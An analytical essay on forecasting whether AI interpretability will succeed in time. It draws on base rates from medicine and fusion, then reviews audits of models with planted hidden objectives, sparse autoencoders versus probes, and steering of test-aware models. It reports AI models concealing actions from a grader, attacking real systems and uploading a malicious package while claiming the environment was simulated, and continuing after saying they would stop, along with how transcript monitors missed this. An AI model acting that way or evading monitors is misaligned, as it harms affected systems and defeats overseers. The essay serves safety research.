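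| Few untested steps between result and use | Few for PCSK9 drugs, many for common-disease prediction | Few for vaccine particles by 2020, nearly all for assemblers | Many | In advance, except for unknown steps | Systematic, from medicine |
| An agreed measure of distance to the goal | Yes for sequencing, no for better care | No | Yes, the triple product | From the start | Systematic but indirect |
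| Beating a baseline on the user's own task | Yes for cystic fibrosis drugs, no for early risk scores | Yes for quantum dots in televisions, unknown for many products | Not yet, no plant sells electricity | Once someone ran the comparison | Case comparison |
| Use by people who do not profit from the promise | Yes for some cancer tests, no for the Alzheimer's drug test | Yes for televisions and vaccines | No | Once products or tests were available | Case comparison |
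| A stable definition of success | Yes for the sequence, no for the medical revolution | No | Yes for electricity, no for ignition | By comparing dated documents | Case comparison |
| A low slippage rate | Yes for the sequence, no for the medical revolution | Yes for the market forecast, but only on a broad count | No, about 1 for ITER's first operation | After the first revised date | Case comparison |

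Fame does not show that a research promise will be delivered. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) recounts how a 1994 *Nature* cover announced the discovery of an osteoporosis gene. The original study claimed that variants of the gene explained 75% of the genetic variation in bone density, and it received more than 1,000 citations. A later study about 100 times larger found no link between these variants and bone density or fractures.

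### Signals with systematic evidence

The best evidence concerns falling costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied cost records for 53 technologies. In their model, a technology's cost falls by a certain percentage in an average year, with random shocks that are correlated between neighbouring years. They tested the model by forecasting from past dates and comparing the forecasts with actual costs. The spread of the errors roughly matched the model's prediction, so forecasters can estimate how far off a cost forecast is likely to be.

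Under another rule, Wright's law, cost depends on how much of a product people have made rather than how much time has passed. If so, a funder could make a technology cheaper sooner by buying more of it. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than a trend over time, so these forecasts give little help in deciding whether buying more would lower costs sooner.

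Cost trends are misleading when they track the wrong result. Sequencing became vastly cheaper, for example, without a comparable fall in the cost of improving patients' treatment. Similarly, the monthly bill for running an interpretability tool could fall while the cost of finding each confirmed problem stayed the same.

Each untested step lowers a project's chance of reaching use. For the 101 discoveries, multiplying the chances at the four stages (27%, 70%, 26% and 20%) gives the final figure of 1%. Even if a project has a 70% chance at each of four untested steps once the earlier ones have succeeded, its chance of reaching use is only 24%. The PCSK9 drugs had fewer steps left to test because of the studies of people born with a faulty copy of the gene.

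Nobody can count a step they don't know about, such as overcoming the later immune barriers that surprised xenotransplantation researchers. Passing a step also means little if failing would not have stopped the project. Ioannidis describes a study of 1,026 experimental stroke treatments. The ones that went on to human testing had worked no better in animals than the ones that didn't.

There is only indirect evidence that fields with an agreed measure of progress are more likely to deliver on their promises. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative forecasts were the most accurate, and making one requires something to measure. But fusion researchers have had an excellent measure, the triple product, since the 1950s and still have no power plant. The triple product can't be used to predict how much the next machine will cost or whether a government will pay for it.

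### Signals that rest on case comparison

The most direct sign that a method will help its users is that it beats a baseline on their own task. Even this sign misled people in HIV research. Before truly effective drugs became available, 25 randomised trials reported treatments that helped patients live longer, and Ioannidis considers several of those benefits no longer credible.

Small trials can easily produce false successes. Suppose researchers test 110 treatments, 10 of which work, and each trial has a 20% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5% chance of reporting a benefit that isn't there. On average, the trials will detect 2 of the 10 good treatments and report a false benefit for 5 of the other 100, so only 2 of the 7 apparent successes will be real. A funder should therefore ask for a second successful trial, preferably from a different team.

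When people with nothing to gain from a tool's promise keep using it, that is evidence that it works, because they can stop if it disappoints them. Most Alzheimer's specialists saw little value in a genetic test for drug response while outsiders were still praising it. But many users can be wrong at once. Many doctors prescribed hormone therapy after menopause partly to protect the heart, until large trials contradicted that benefit. A contract for later delivery is weaker evidence than use. Microsoft agreed in 2023 to buy electricity from Helion's first fusion plant, which shows interest but not that the plant will work.

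A cruder version of this signal, the number and variety of products on sale, did badly in a systematic test. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) compared two models that forecast which capabilities would advance in each year from 2005 to 2023. One used four facts about past advances, and the other added 20 indicators about products. The extra indicators made the rankings worse in most years, and the larger model was overconfident when it gave an advance a high chance. This is a reason for caution about product data, but the study did not test disinterested use, because it did not separate users who profited from a promise from those who didn't.

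A stable definition mainly helps people judge a promise fairly. Kott and Perconti's 81 predictions scored 76% on average, but 81% if a prediction only had to be at least half right, and 89% if it only had to point to a research direction that was still active and had made progress. This does not show that projects with stable definitions succeed more often. A funder who held Pfizer to its first goal for sildenafil, treating a type of chest pain called angina, would have missed a valuable drug that the company went on to sell very successfully as Viagra.

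Slippage rates have misled people in both directions. Nanotechnology's trillion-dollar market arrived two years early, but only when counted very broadly. The James Webb Space Telescope, which NASA had planned to launch in 2007, launched in December 2021 and has worked very well. The rate was a fair warning about genomic medicine. In the 11 years after his 1999 lecture, Collins moved most of the revolution back by 10 to 20 years, a slippage rate of 0.9 to 1.8. But nobody could have calculated that rate before 2010, so this signal can't help in judging a new promise.

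### Hindsight, survivors and the choice of comparison

Signals that fit a few known outcomes are easy to find. If a coin toss decided whether a signal was present in each of three cases, the signal would match all three outcomes one time in eight. Someone who considered 40 such signals should therefore expect five perfect matches by luck. Four of the seven signals here rest mainly on comparing cases, which makes them especially vulnerable to this problem.

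A fairer test would use cases that did not inform the list of signals. One person could choose 50 promises from grant programmes in 2005 without checking their outcomes. A second group could score the signals using only documents from that year, and a third could judge the outcomes. Obscure promises would be better than famous ones, because the scorers might remember how the famous ones ended.

Survivorship bias may also make a falling cost look like a more reliable signal than it is, because technologies that never worked may have no cost records and are probably missing from studies like Farmer and Lafond's. The 2008 study of delays has a similar bias because it included only treatments that had become famous. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues avoided much of this bias in 2003 by starting from a dated list of promises, which kept the failures in the count.

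The choice of reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison, can matter more than any of the signals. Success rates range from 1% for discoveries leading to a widely used treatment to 87% for forecasts about military information technology. A forecaster who looks at the rates first may be tempted to choose the class that supports a favourite conclusion. It is better to first write down who made the promise, how far ahead they were looking and what would count as success, then find cases that match.

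A reference class that matches the case more closely usually contains fewer examples. The 20% approval rate for cancer treatments comes from 3 successes among 15, which is compatible with a true rate from 7% to 45%. The 5% rate across all 281 treatments is more precise but mixes cancer with stroke and depression. A forecaster can report both rates and start from an estimate between them.

The signals can then move that starting estimate up or down, but they overlap. An agreed measure makes it easier to keep a project's definition stable and to notice when its dates slip, so raising the odds separately for each of these three signals counts some of the same evidence more than once.

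## Testing interpretability against simpler methods

Researchers can already test whether interpretability tools beat a baseline, so a funder does not have to wait years to find out. Researchers have run such comparisons several times since 2025, mostly on planted problems or narrow tasks. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues called the safety benefit of understanding models largely untested. They add that it is unclear whether current methods suit the most serious failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

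### What a fair test needs

Testers can count what a tool missed only if they already know the right answer, so they usually plant a problem in a model.

The baseline should be whatever a competent developer would otherwise use, tuned with as much care as the new tool. A deception detector that beats a keyword search is not much use if a second language model does better by reading the transcript.

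The team using interpretability and the team using simpler methods should have equal access and effort, apart from the one thing under test. If one team gets the model's internals and also an extra week, its success does not show that the internals helped. The test should also include conditions unlike those the tool was built in. For example, a probe trained on short, made-up lies should be tested on something like a long transcript of an agent writing code.

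Fair tests of auditing also need many audits. Suppose auditors find the planted problem half the time without internal access and 70% of the time with it. Researchers would need about 93 audits of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Audits of models with planted problems

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's practice audit with four teams in detail. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a program that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues wanted a language model that secretly aimed for high scores even where the scoring was mistaken. They trained it on invented documents about 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as giving extra credit to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of these errors.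 It also exploited some of the others, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just specific habits.

The three teams that discovered the aim could all inspect the model's internals and search its training data. The team that failed could only send prompts and read the replies.

The winning teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, so this result doesn't show that interpretability made the difference, although people often read it that way. The training data included the invented documents, so an auditor who noticed chocolate in odd places could search for it and read the explanation. With only four teams, the result could also be chance. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. To separate the effects of the two kinds of access, researchers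 would need four groups of auditors: one with internals, one with training data, one with both and one with neither.

Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*, using an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and gave the agent different sets of tools. The agent did best with black-box tools, particularly those that used other models to write a wide variety of prompts. Interpretability tools sometimes helped. But some tools that produced good evidence when tested on their own did not help the agent reach the right answer, so a tool's score on such tests poorly predicts how useful it will be in an audit.

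Hidden behaviours were also easier to find when researchers had trained them into a model using invented documents rather than example conversations. Marks and colleagues relied partly on invented documents, so their teams may have had one of the easier cases.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They compared each neuron in a model before and after extra training. The differences helped an auditor find behaviours that the extra training had introduced, including backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only after a trigger. This method could help a developer check the effects of new training data, but it is less useful for problems the model already had before the extra training.

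### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

The clearest negative results concern SAEs. In March 2025 Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of several detectors they had trained to identify harmful intent in users' prompts. They tried the detectors on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, including jailbreaks.

An ordinary probe on the model's raw activations was almost perfect. A detector based on the single best SAE feature did badly even on the training examples, and one that combined about 20 features fitted those examples well but was clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training SAEs on chat conversations, which were closer to the task, closed only about half the gap. The researchers decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

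*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) is important because a poor result on one task might be bad luck. It covered 113 datasets and four situations where SAEs might be expected to help: few training examples, far more examples of one answer than another, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. The researchers tried several standard classifiers and kept whichever did best on examples held back from training. Adding an SAE-based classifier to the set did not consistently improve the results.

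SAEs beat simpler methods on some of the 113 datasets, but with that many datasets, a few wins could easily be luck. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods exposed faulty labels and misleading patterns in the data about as well as SAEs did.

The two studies are not fully independent, because Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. Their agreement is still convincing, because both researchers had put a great deal of effort into SAEs and had little to gain from showing that SAEs did not work. Anthropic had reported similar signs in 2024, when it built detectors for questions about biological weapons. It found that SAE features had advantages in a few situations, but that raw activations were a strong baseline and might be preferable when accuracy mattered most.

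All these researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, but that is harder to test. A fair test would measure whether people discover more real problems per day by browsing SAE features than by reading transcripts.

The probes that beat SAEs also read the model's internal activity, so these results favor one interpretability method over another. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compares probes with a black-box alternative, separate classifiers, for detecting jailbreaks. A probe did about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. A detector made by retraining the main model's final layer beat separate classifiers a quarter of the main model's size.

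A classifier that small is a weak baseline, but a probe that needs almost no extra compute can be valuable as a first filter. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and a probe flags 50,000 conversations, including 950 of the harmful ones. A more compute-intensive monitor then has to read only 5% of the traffic. But the system misses at least 50 harmful conversations, and the developer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

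Whether probes can detect deception is much less certain. Anthropic tested probes on models with planted triggers, and they worked across several models, triggers and kinds of bad behaviour, such as insulting the user and writing vulnerable code. The researchers left open whether probes would also detect deception that arose naturally. The probes may have worked so well because the planted triggers affected the models' activations unusually strongly.

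### Steering a model that recognises tests

Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its measured misbehaviour from 0% to roughly 8%. This is a different kind of success, because it revealed something Anthropic's ordinary tests had missed, but there was no known correct figure to check the 8% against.

Two comparisons would make results like this more convincing. Researchers can subtract random directions of the same strength to check whether any disturbance of that size makes the model behave worse. They can also try black-box alternatives, such as rewriting a test to look more like real use, or editing the model's written reasoning so that its conclusion is that the situation is real.

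In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested steering on a case with a known answer. They trained a model to write type hints (labels in code that show what kind of data it handles) when it recognised a test, but not in ordinary use. They then steered the model with a direction they had found in it before this training. Steering made the model behave much as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test.

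This is good evidence that steering can undo test awareness in at least one model. But a habit of writing type hints is very different from a plan to deceive, and a model with more at stake might represent its suspicion that it is being tested in several ways. Test awareness is also becoming more common. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be even more aware of tests than Claude Opus 4.6.

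### Internal evidence in Anthropic's own assessments

Anthropic's 2026 reports show how internal evidence performs in everyday safety work. For Mythos Preview, the company trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of the methods, reports that the SAE yielded features such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that features related to concealment and manipulation were active while the model broke rules. In one training episode, the model considered how to hide its actions from an automated grader without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

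A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning would have missed that episode, which is a point in favour of internal evidence. However, the rule-breaking was visible in the model's actions, so the features mainly helped to explain it. Using them for detection would also require knowing how often they are active during harmless work, such as writing a spy story.

Internal evidence did not make Anthropic more confident overall. In its August risk report, the company raised its rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", and raised the rating to reflect uncertainty rather than new evidence. A tool that could reliably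 rule out dangerous tendencies could have reduced that uncertainty.

The September investigation is more informative because Anthropic applied internal and external methods to the same events. In four incidents, Claude models attacked real systems during security exercises whose instructions wrongly said the models had no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing that the internet was simulated. The researchers wanted to know whether the model's internal state matched what it wrote.

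Researchers used plain-language descriptions of activations and the template lens, a newer tool that measures how closely an activation resembles the average one before a given word. The model's text called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%), the descriptions suggested that it was real. The template lens showed signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text.

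Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own. The descriptions can include made-up details, and some have an innocent explanation. For example, "building a justification for continuing" might only describe the argument the model was writing out at the time.

A control for another model in the investigation was probably too small to be conclusive. The researchers asked this model whether it would continue if its target were real. It said no in 225 of 300 replies, but it carried on anyway in 210 of those and stopped in only 15. The descriptions showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable sign in replies where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If the control group were only those 15 replies, there would be a 48% chance of finding no sign even if rationalisation were equally common in both groups.

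Simpler methods produced larger effects. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real in its written reasoning. The researchers also edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. With stronger signs of a real system, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it attacked about as often as before. When the transcript included a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

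These experiments needed no access to activations. They support the conclusion that the model's doubts had little effect on its actions until the evidence was unmistakable, which is a stronger conclusion than the internal evidence supports. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That preference could change as people learn to use the newer tools.

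Anthropic first found the incidents by searching transcripts. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, and its investigators could not identify a single root cause for the biased reasoning. The company had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Better interpretability tools might not have helped with that gap, because they can only read the activations a model produces in situations that someone has thought to test.

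### Are neurons or learned features the right units?

Researchers disagree about what to study as well as how useful the tools are. In October 2023 Anthropic wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand. The leading explanation for why one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. SAEs were meant to separate these concepts, and Anthropic made building them for larger models a major priority.

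Several groups have since challenged the move away from neurons. In November 2025, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce showed that circuits built directly from a small number of neurons could still reflect what the model was doing. If that holds widely, researchers may not need to train a second network before starting work.

Cammarata goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

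Cammarata thinks many neurons seem to mix unrelated things only because researchers see the end of a gradual process. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure depends on how one counts weak activations and what one accepts as a single job.

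A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more formal tests. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among one group of neurons in a different Qwen model raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a vague description such as "places in America" would distinguish a passage about Colorado from most random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its activity with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

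Those results might not make large models easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, tested 23 open models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons. Even a person who could understand each neuron separately would find it hard to follow 286,000 at once.

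The reply also found that Tigges and colleagues had left some always-active neurons out of their count. Including these neurons raises the share kept in the model from about 8% to 18%. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs, though at least some of the work will probably transfer.

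Anthropic's two-part study supports a more modest version of the case for neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But the same neuron can do different jobs at different times. One neuron supplies the name "John" for a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel and also for one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

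In the second part, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful. They chose neurons by activity and effects, without training a new detector or labelling examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods.

The relevant comparison depends on the task. A developer with thousands of labelled examples should probably use a trained classifier. A new kind of misbehaviour may have no labelled examples yet, in which case a neuron that works immediately could be very useful. But a second language model can also flag text using a written description of the misbehaviour, so it should be included in the comparison.

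Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", which developers use to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Other researchers had already seen such knowledge return after brief retraining, so examining the neurons mainly helped show how the methods hid it.

### What the reversal means for a forecast

If neurons were readable all along, much of the field spent about three years working around a problem it had partly misunderstood. The disappointments with SAEs would then be weaker evidence against ambitious interpretability, because researchers may have been using the wrong units. But researchers would also have agreed on something basic and been wrong. That is a reason to be careful with the new view too, especially since most of the evidence for it is only weeks old.

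The dispute over whether neurons are good units should change a forecast only as much as the outcome depends on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ambitious interpretability has a 10% chance of success if neurons are good units and a 2% chance if they are not. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 60% confident that neurons are good units should raise the overall chance from about 4% to 7%. The forecast for probes should hardly change, because a probe can read a pattern of activations without anyone knowing what each neuron does.

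A prediction that the two sides disagree about would help. For example, both could try to predict how a model will behave after a specific change to its internals, one using neuron descriptions and the other using SAE features, with the same amount of compute. inneratom-ai also plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure, but it is less useful here because the result depends on what counts as one job.

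### Can interpretability reliably find deception?

In May 2025 Nanda gave a reason for doubt that does not depend on which units researchers choose. Nanda had come to think that many people in AI safety were holding black-box methods to a stricter standard than interpretability when they argued that looking inside a deceptive model was the only reliable way to catch it. Their reasoning, which Nanda had once accepted, was that such a model can write whatever its overseers want to read, but faking its internal activity would be much harder.

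Nanda's main objection is that researchers who find no mechanism for deception may have missed one, though finding one would be informative. Their tools leave errors, and nobody knows whether understanding 90% or 99.9% of a model would be enough. One reader suggested running only the part of the model that people understood. Nanda replied that this part might still carry hidden information in the exact values of its activations, and that many parts that make sense separately could combine in unexpected ways.

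How much a negative result lowers the chance that a model is deceptive depends on the tool's detection rate. Suppose that chance is 10%, and a tool that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance falls to about 5% if the tool catches half of deceptive models, and to about 0.1% if it catches 99%. No one knows which detection rate is closer to the truth for deception that arises naturally.

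For now, Nanda still favours interpretability as one of a collection of imperfect safeguards. He doubts that any current method, internal or external, could provide something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe from an AI far more capable than people. He is unsure how much this would change if large numbers of AI systems did the research.

How much an imperfect interpretability tool adds depends on which cases it catches. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80% of dangerous models and the tool catches 50%. If the tool catches only models that the tests already catch, the two together still miss 20%. If they work independently, they miss 10%. In the best case, the tool catches every model that the tests miss. The 50% figure alone doesn't show which of these is true, so a funder should ask how often the tool catches dangerous models that the tests miss.

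The September investigation offers some evidence that safeguards fail in different ways. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Classifiers that use probes flagged more than 40% of the actions. They were much harder to fool, but they were built to block hacking in general and would have stopped a legitimate security exercise too. Anthropic does not use them in such exercises because they flag so much.

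One reader of Nanda's argument accepted the case for partial evidence but thought that written reasoning might be unavailable in the models that matter most. The reader preferred safeguards that work even if nobody can tell whether a model is deceptive, such as limiting what an AI agent can do without permission. The reader also noted that developers might have to convince other people that a model was deceptive, and doubted that internal evidence would convince them. A board or regulator may well find a transcript of an attack more persuasive than an unusual activation.

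Another reader pointed out that published comparisons may overstate how well black-box methods work relative to methods that use internal evidence. Companies train their models heavily to sound friendly and honest, but researchers usually don't do this to the models they build for experiments, so asking a model about its aims may work better in the laboratory than in a real product.

### Scoring interpretability on the seven signals

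These results let us score interpretability on the signals drawn from earlier fields. "Confidence" means how likely the score is to stay the same after another year of evidence.

| Signal | Score | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cost per useful result | Unknown | Probes cost almost nothing to run, but developers do not report the cost of each confirmed problem | Low |
| Few untested steps between result and use | Yes for detecting known misuse, no for detecting deception | Probes detect jailbreaks and planted triggers, but their detection rate for natural deception is unknown | Medium |
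| An agreed measure of distance to the goal | No | Better SAE reconstruction did not reliably produce better tools, and audits use different planted problems | High |
| Beating a baseline on the user's own task | Yes for cheap monitoring, mostly no for SAE classifiers, mixed for audits | Cunningham, Smith, Kantamneni, Sheshadri and their colleagues | Medium |
| Use by people who do not profit from the promise | Little so far | The best-documented use is by Anthropic, on its own models | Low |
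| A stable definition of success | No | Two leading teams have moved away from full understanding, and researchers dispute the basic units | High |
| A low slippage rate | Too early to say | The 2027 goal is not yet due, and Anthropic retired its October 2026 goal without a new date | Low |

The score for beating a baseline is the most debatable. Someone who mainly wants affordable monitoring could reasonably call it a clear yes, because probes are already useful and cost very little money, while someone who hopes to certify that a model is not deceptive would call it a no. The fairest summary is probably that simple internal tools have proved useful, but complicated ones have usually not yet justified their extra cost.

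The score for disinterested use may be the first of these to change. By September, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had agreed to investigate the four incidents, with wide access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. If METR reaches an important conclusion from evidence about the model's internals that it could not have reached from the transcripts, that would be a stronger endorsement of interpretability than Anthropic's use of its own tools.

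## Estimating whether interpretability will deliver in time

A forecaster can turn the scorecard into a probability by starting from a base rate and adjusting it for each signal. Interpretability also has a deadline, because a tool is much less useful if it arrives after the AI it was meant to check. The estimate therefore needs both the chance that the tool ever works and the chance that it arrives before that AI. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured how strongly each signal predicts success.

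### From a base rate to a probability

The promise here is that interpretability will reliably detect most problems in a leading model. If about 10% of comparable promises eventually come true, which is somewhat higher than the overall approval rates in the medical studies, the odds of this one coming true are 1 to 9.

The forecaster then chooses a likelihood ratio for each signal. This is the share of kept promises that showed the signal, divided by the share of broken promises that did. For example, if 60% of kept promises and 20% of broken ones involved beating a baseline early, the ratio is 3.

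| Signal | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Few untested steps, since probes already detect known misuse | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Beating a baseline, since probes match costlier classifiers on jailbreaks | 3 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| No agreed measure of distance to the goal | 0.7 | 4.2 to 9 | 32% |
| No stable definition of success | 0.6 | 2.52 to 9 | 22% |

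The 22% is probably too high because the two favourable signals rest on much the same experiments with probes. Multiplying 2 by 3 assumes that the signals are separate evidence. If nearly every field that beats a baseline also has few untested steps left, a forecaster who knows that a field beats a baseline learns almost nothing more from how few steps remain. Treating the two signals as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 3 lowers the final odds to 1.26 to 9, or about 12%.

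The unfavourable signals overlap too, so merging only the favourable pair would bias the estimate against interpretability. If the forecaster also merges the unfavourable pair into one signal with a ratio of 0.6, the estimate is about 17%.

The base rate matters at least as much as the overlap. With only the favourable pair merged, a forecaster who starts at 5% ends at 6%, and one who starts at 20% ends at 24%. Two forecasters who agree on all the evidence about interpretability can still differ by a factor of four because they chose different reference classes.

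### The race against more capable AI

Let *m_I* be the median number of years until the interpretability tool arrives, and *m_A* the median until an AI arrives that needs it, meaning one able to do great harm and to hide its intentions from behavioural tests. We can set *m_I* to 7.5 years, the midpoint of Amodei's range, and *m_A* to either 2 or 5 years.

The simplest model gives both events exponentially distributed waiting times, and makes them independent. An event with an exponential waiting time is as likely to happen next month as in any later month, provided it hasn't happened yet. A tool with a median of 7.5 years has an 8.8% chance of arriving in the first year. If it doesn't, it has an 8.8% chance in the second. The chance that the tool comes first follows in three steps:

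1. An exponential waiting time with median *m* has a constant rate of ln 2/*m* per year, where ln 2 is about 0.69.
2. The tool's rate is therefore ln 2/*m_I*, and the AI's is ln 2/*m_A*.
3. The chance that the tool comes first is its share of the combined rate, which simplifies to *m_A*/(*m_I* + *m_A*).

If the median time to develop the tool is 7.5 years, the tool arrives before the deadline 21% of the time when the median time to the deadline is 2 years, and 40% of the time when it is 5 years.

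Both figures assume that the tool eventually arrives. If the chance of that is 12%, the chance of getting it in time is about 3% with the 2-year deadline and 5% with the 5-year one. Using 7.5 years as the median without assuming eventual arrival would imply a 50% chance of success within 7.5 years, which is far more optimistic than the estimate from the signals.

The chances also depend on the starting date. Amodei gave his range in April 2025, so its midpoint is October 2032, less than six years away. Counting 7.5 years from December 2026 assumes the date has slipped by a year for every year that has passed. Without that delay, the chances of coming first would be 26% and 46%.

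The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* compares Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years for interpretability with human-level AI arriving "as early as 2027". This makes the gap look wider than it is, because it pairs a typical date for interpretability with an early date for human-level AI.

In this model, the tool's chance of coming first depends only on the ratio of the two medians, so a small delay to the AI can raise it a lot. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If a slowdown moved the AI's median from 2 years to 3, the tool's chance of coming first would rise from 21% to 29%. To get the same improvement from faster research,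 interpretability researchers would have to cut the tool's median from 7.5 years to 5.

### Why the shape of the distribution matters

The exponential model gives a tool that is far from ready a generous 17% chance of arriving within two years, and more than half of the 21% comes from those early arrivals. That might be reasonable if one lucky idea could complete the tool, but it is much less plausible if researchers have to make several discoveries one after another and then test the result on new models.

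At the other extreme, suppose the tool takes exactly 7.5 years. It then comes first only if the AI takes longer, which has a probability of 2^(−7.5/*m_A*), or about 7% for a 2-year median and 35% for a 5-year median.

The truth is probably between these extremes. If researchers need three discoveries in sequence, each with the same average wait, and the overall median is still 7.5 years, the chances are 13% and 37%.

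The shape makes a threefold difference with the short deadline but hardly any with the longer one. A funder who expects dangerous AI within about two years therefore learns little from the tool's median date. It would be more useful to ask the researchers what would have to go right for them to finish within two years.

The result also depends on the distribution assumed for the AI's arrival time. An exponential distribution with a 2-year median leaves a 7% chance that the AI takes more than 7.5 years, and the fixed-date tool can be ready in time only if that happens. Someone who is sure that the AI will arrive within four years should put the tool's chance at zero.

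### How uncertain the deadline is

AI researchers' forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive have moved by decades. The term roughly means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the date by which researchers gave this a 50% chance moved from 2062 in a 2016 survey to 2076 in a 2019 one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a median of 2047 from another survey in 2023, and notes that different wordings of such questions produce substantially different answers.

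If the deadline were 2047, the tool would have about 20 years and a 73% chance of arriving first. That date looks much too late after the progress of the past three years, but forecasts can also be too early. Anthropic had forecast very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in November 2025, predicted that this forecast would be clearly proven wrong by the middle of 2027.

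A forecaster can at least keep the estimated deadline up to date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an expert panel that answered a question about AI's long-term future in the summer of 2025 and answered it again later. Repeated answers to the same wording are easier to interpret than answers from different surveys.

### Automated research moves both dates

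The race formula treats the two dates as independent, but they are linked. AI that can do research may speed up both interpretability and the development of the more capable AI. If it halves both medians, the tool's median arrival time falls to under four years, but its chance of coming first is still 21%. The forecast improves only if AI speeds up interpretability more than the rest of AI research.

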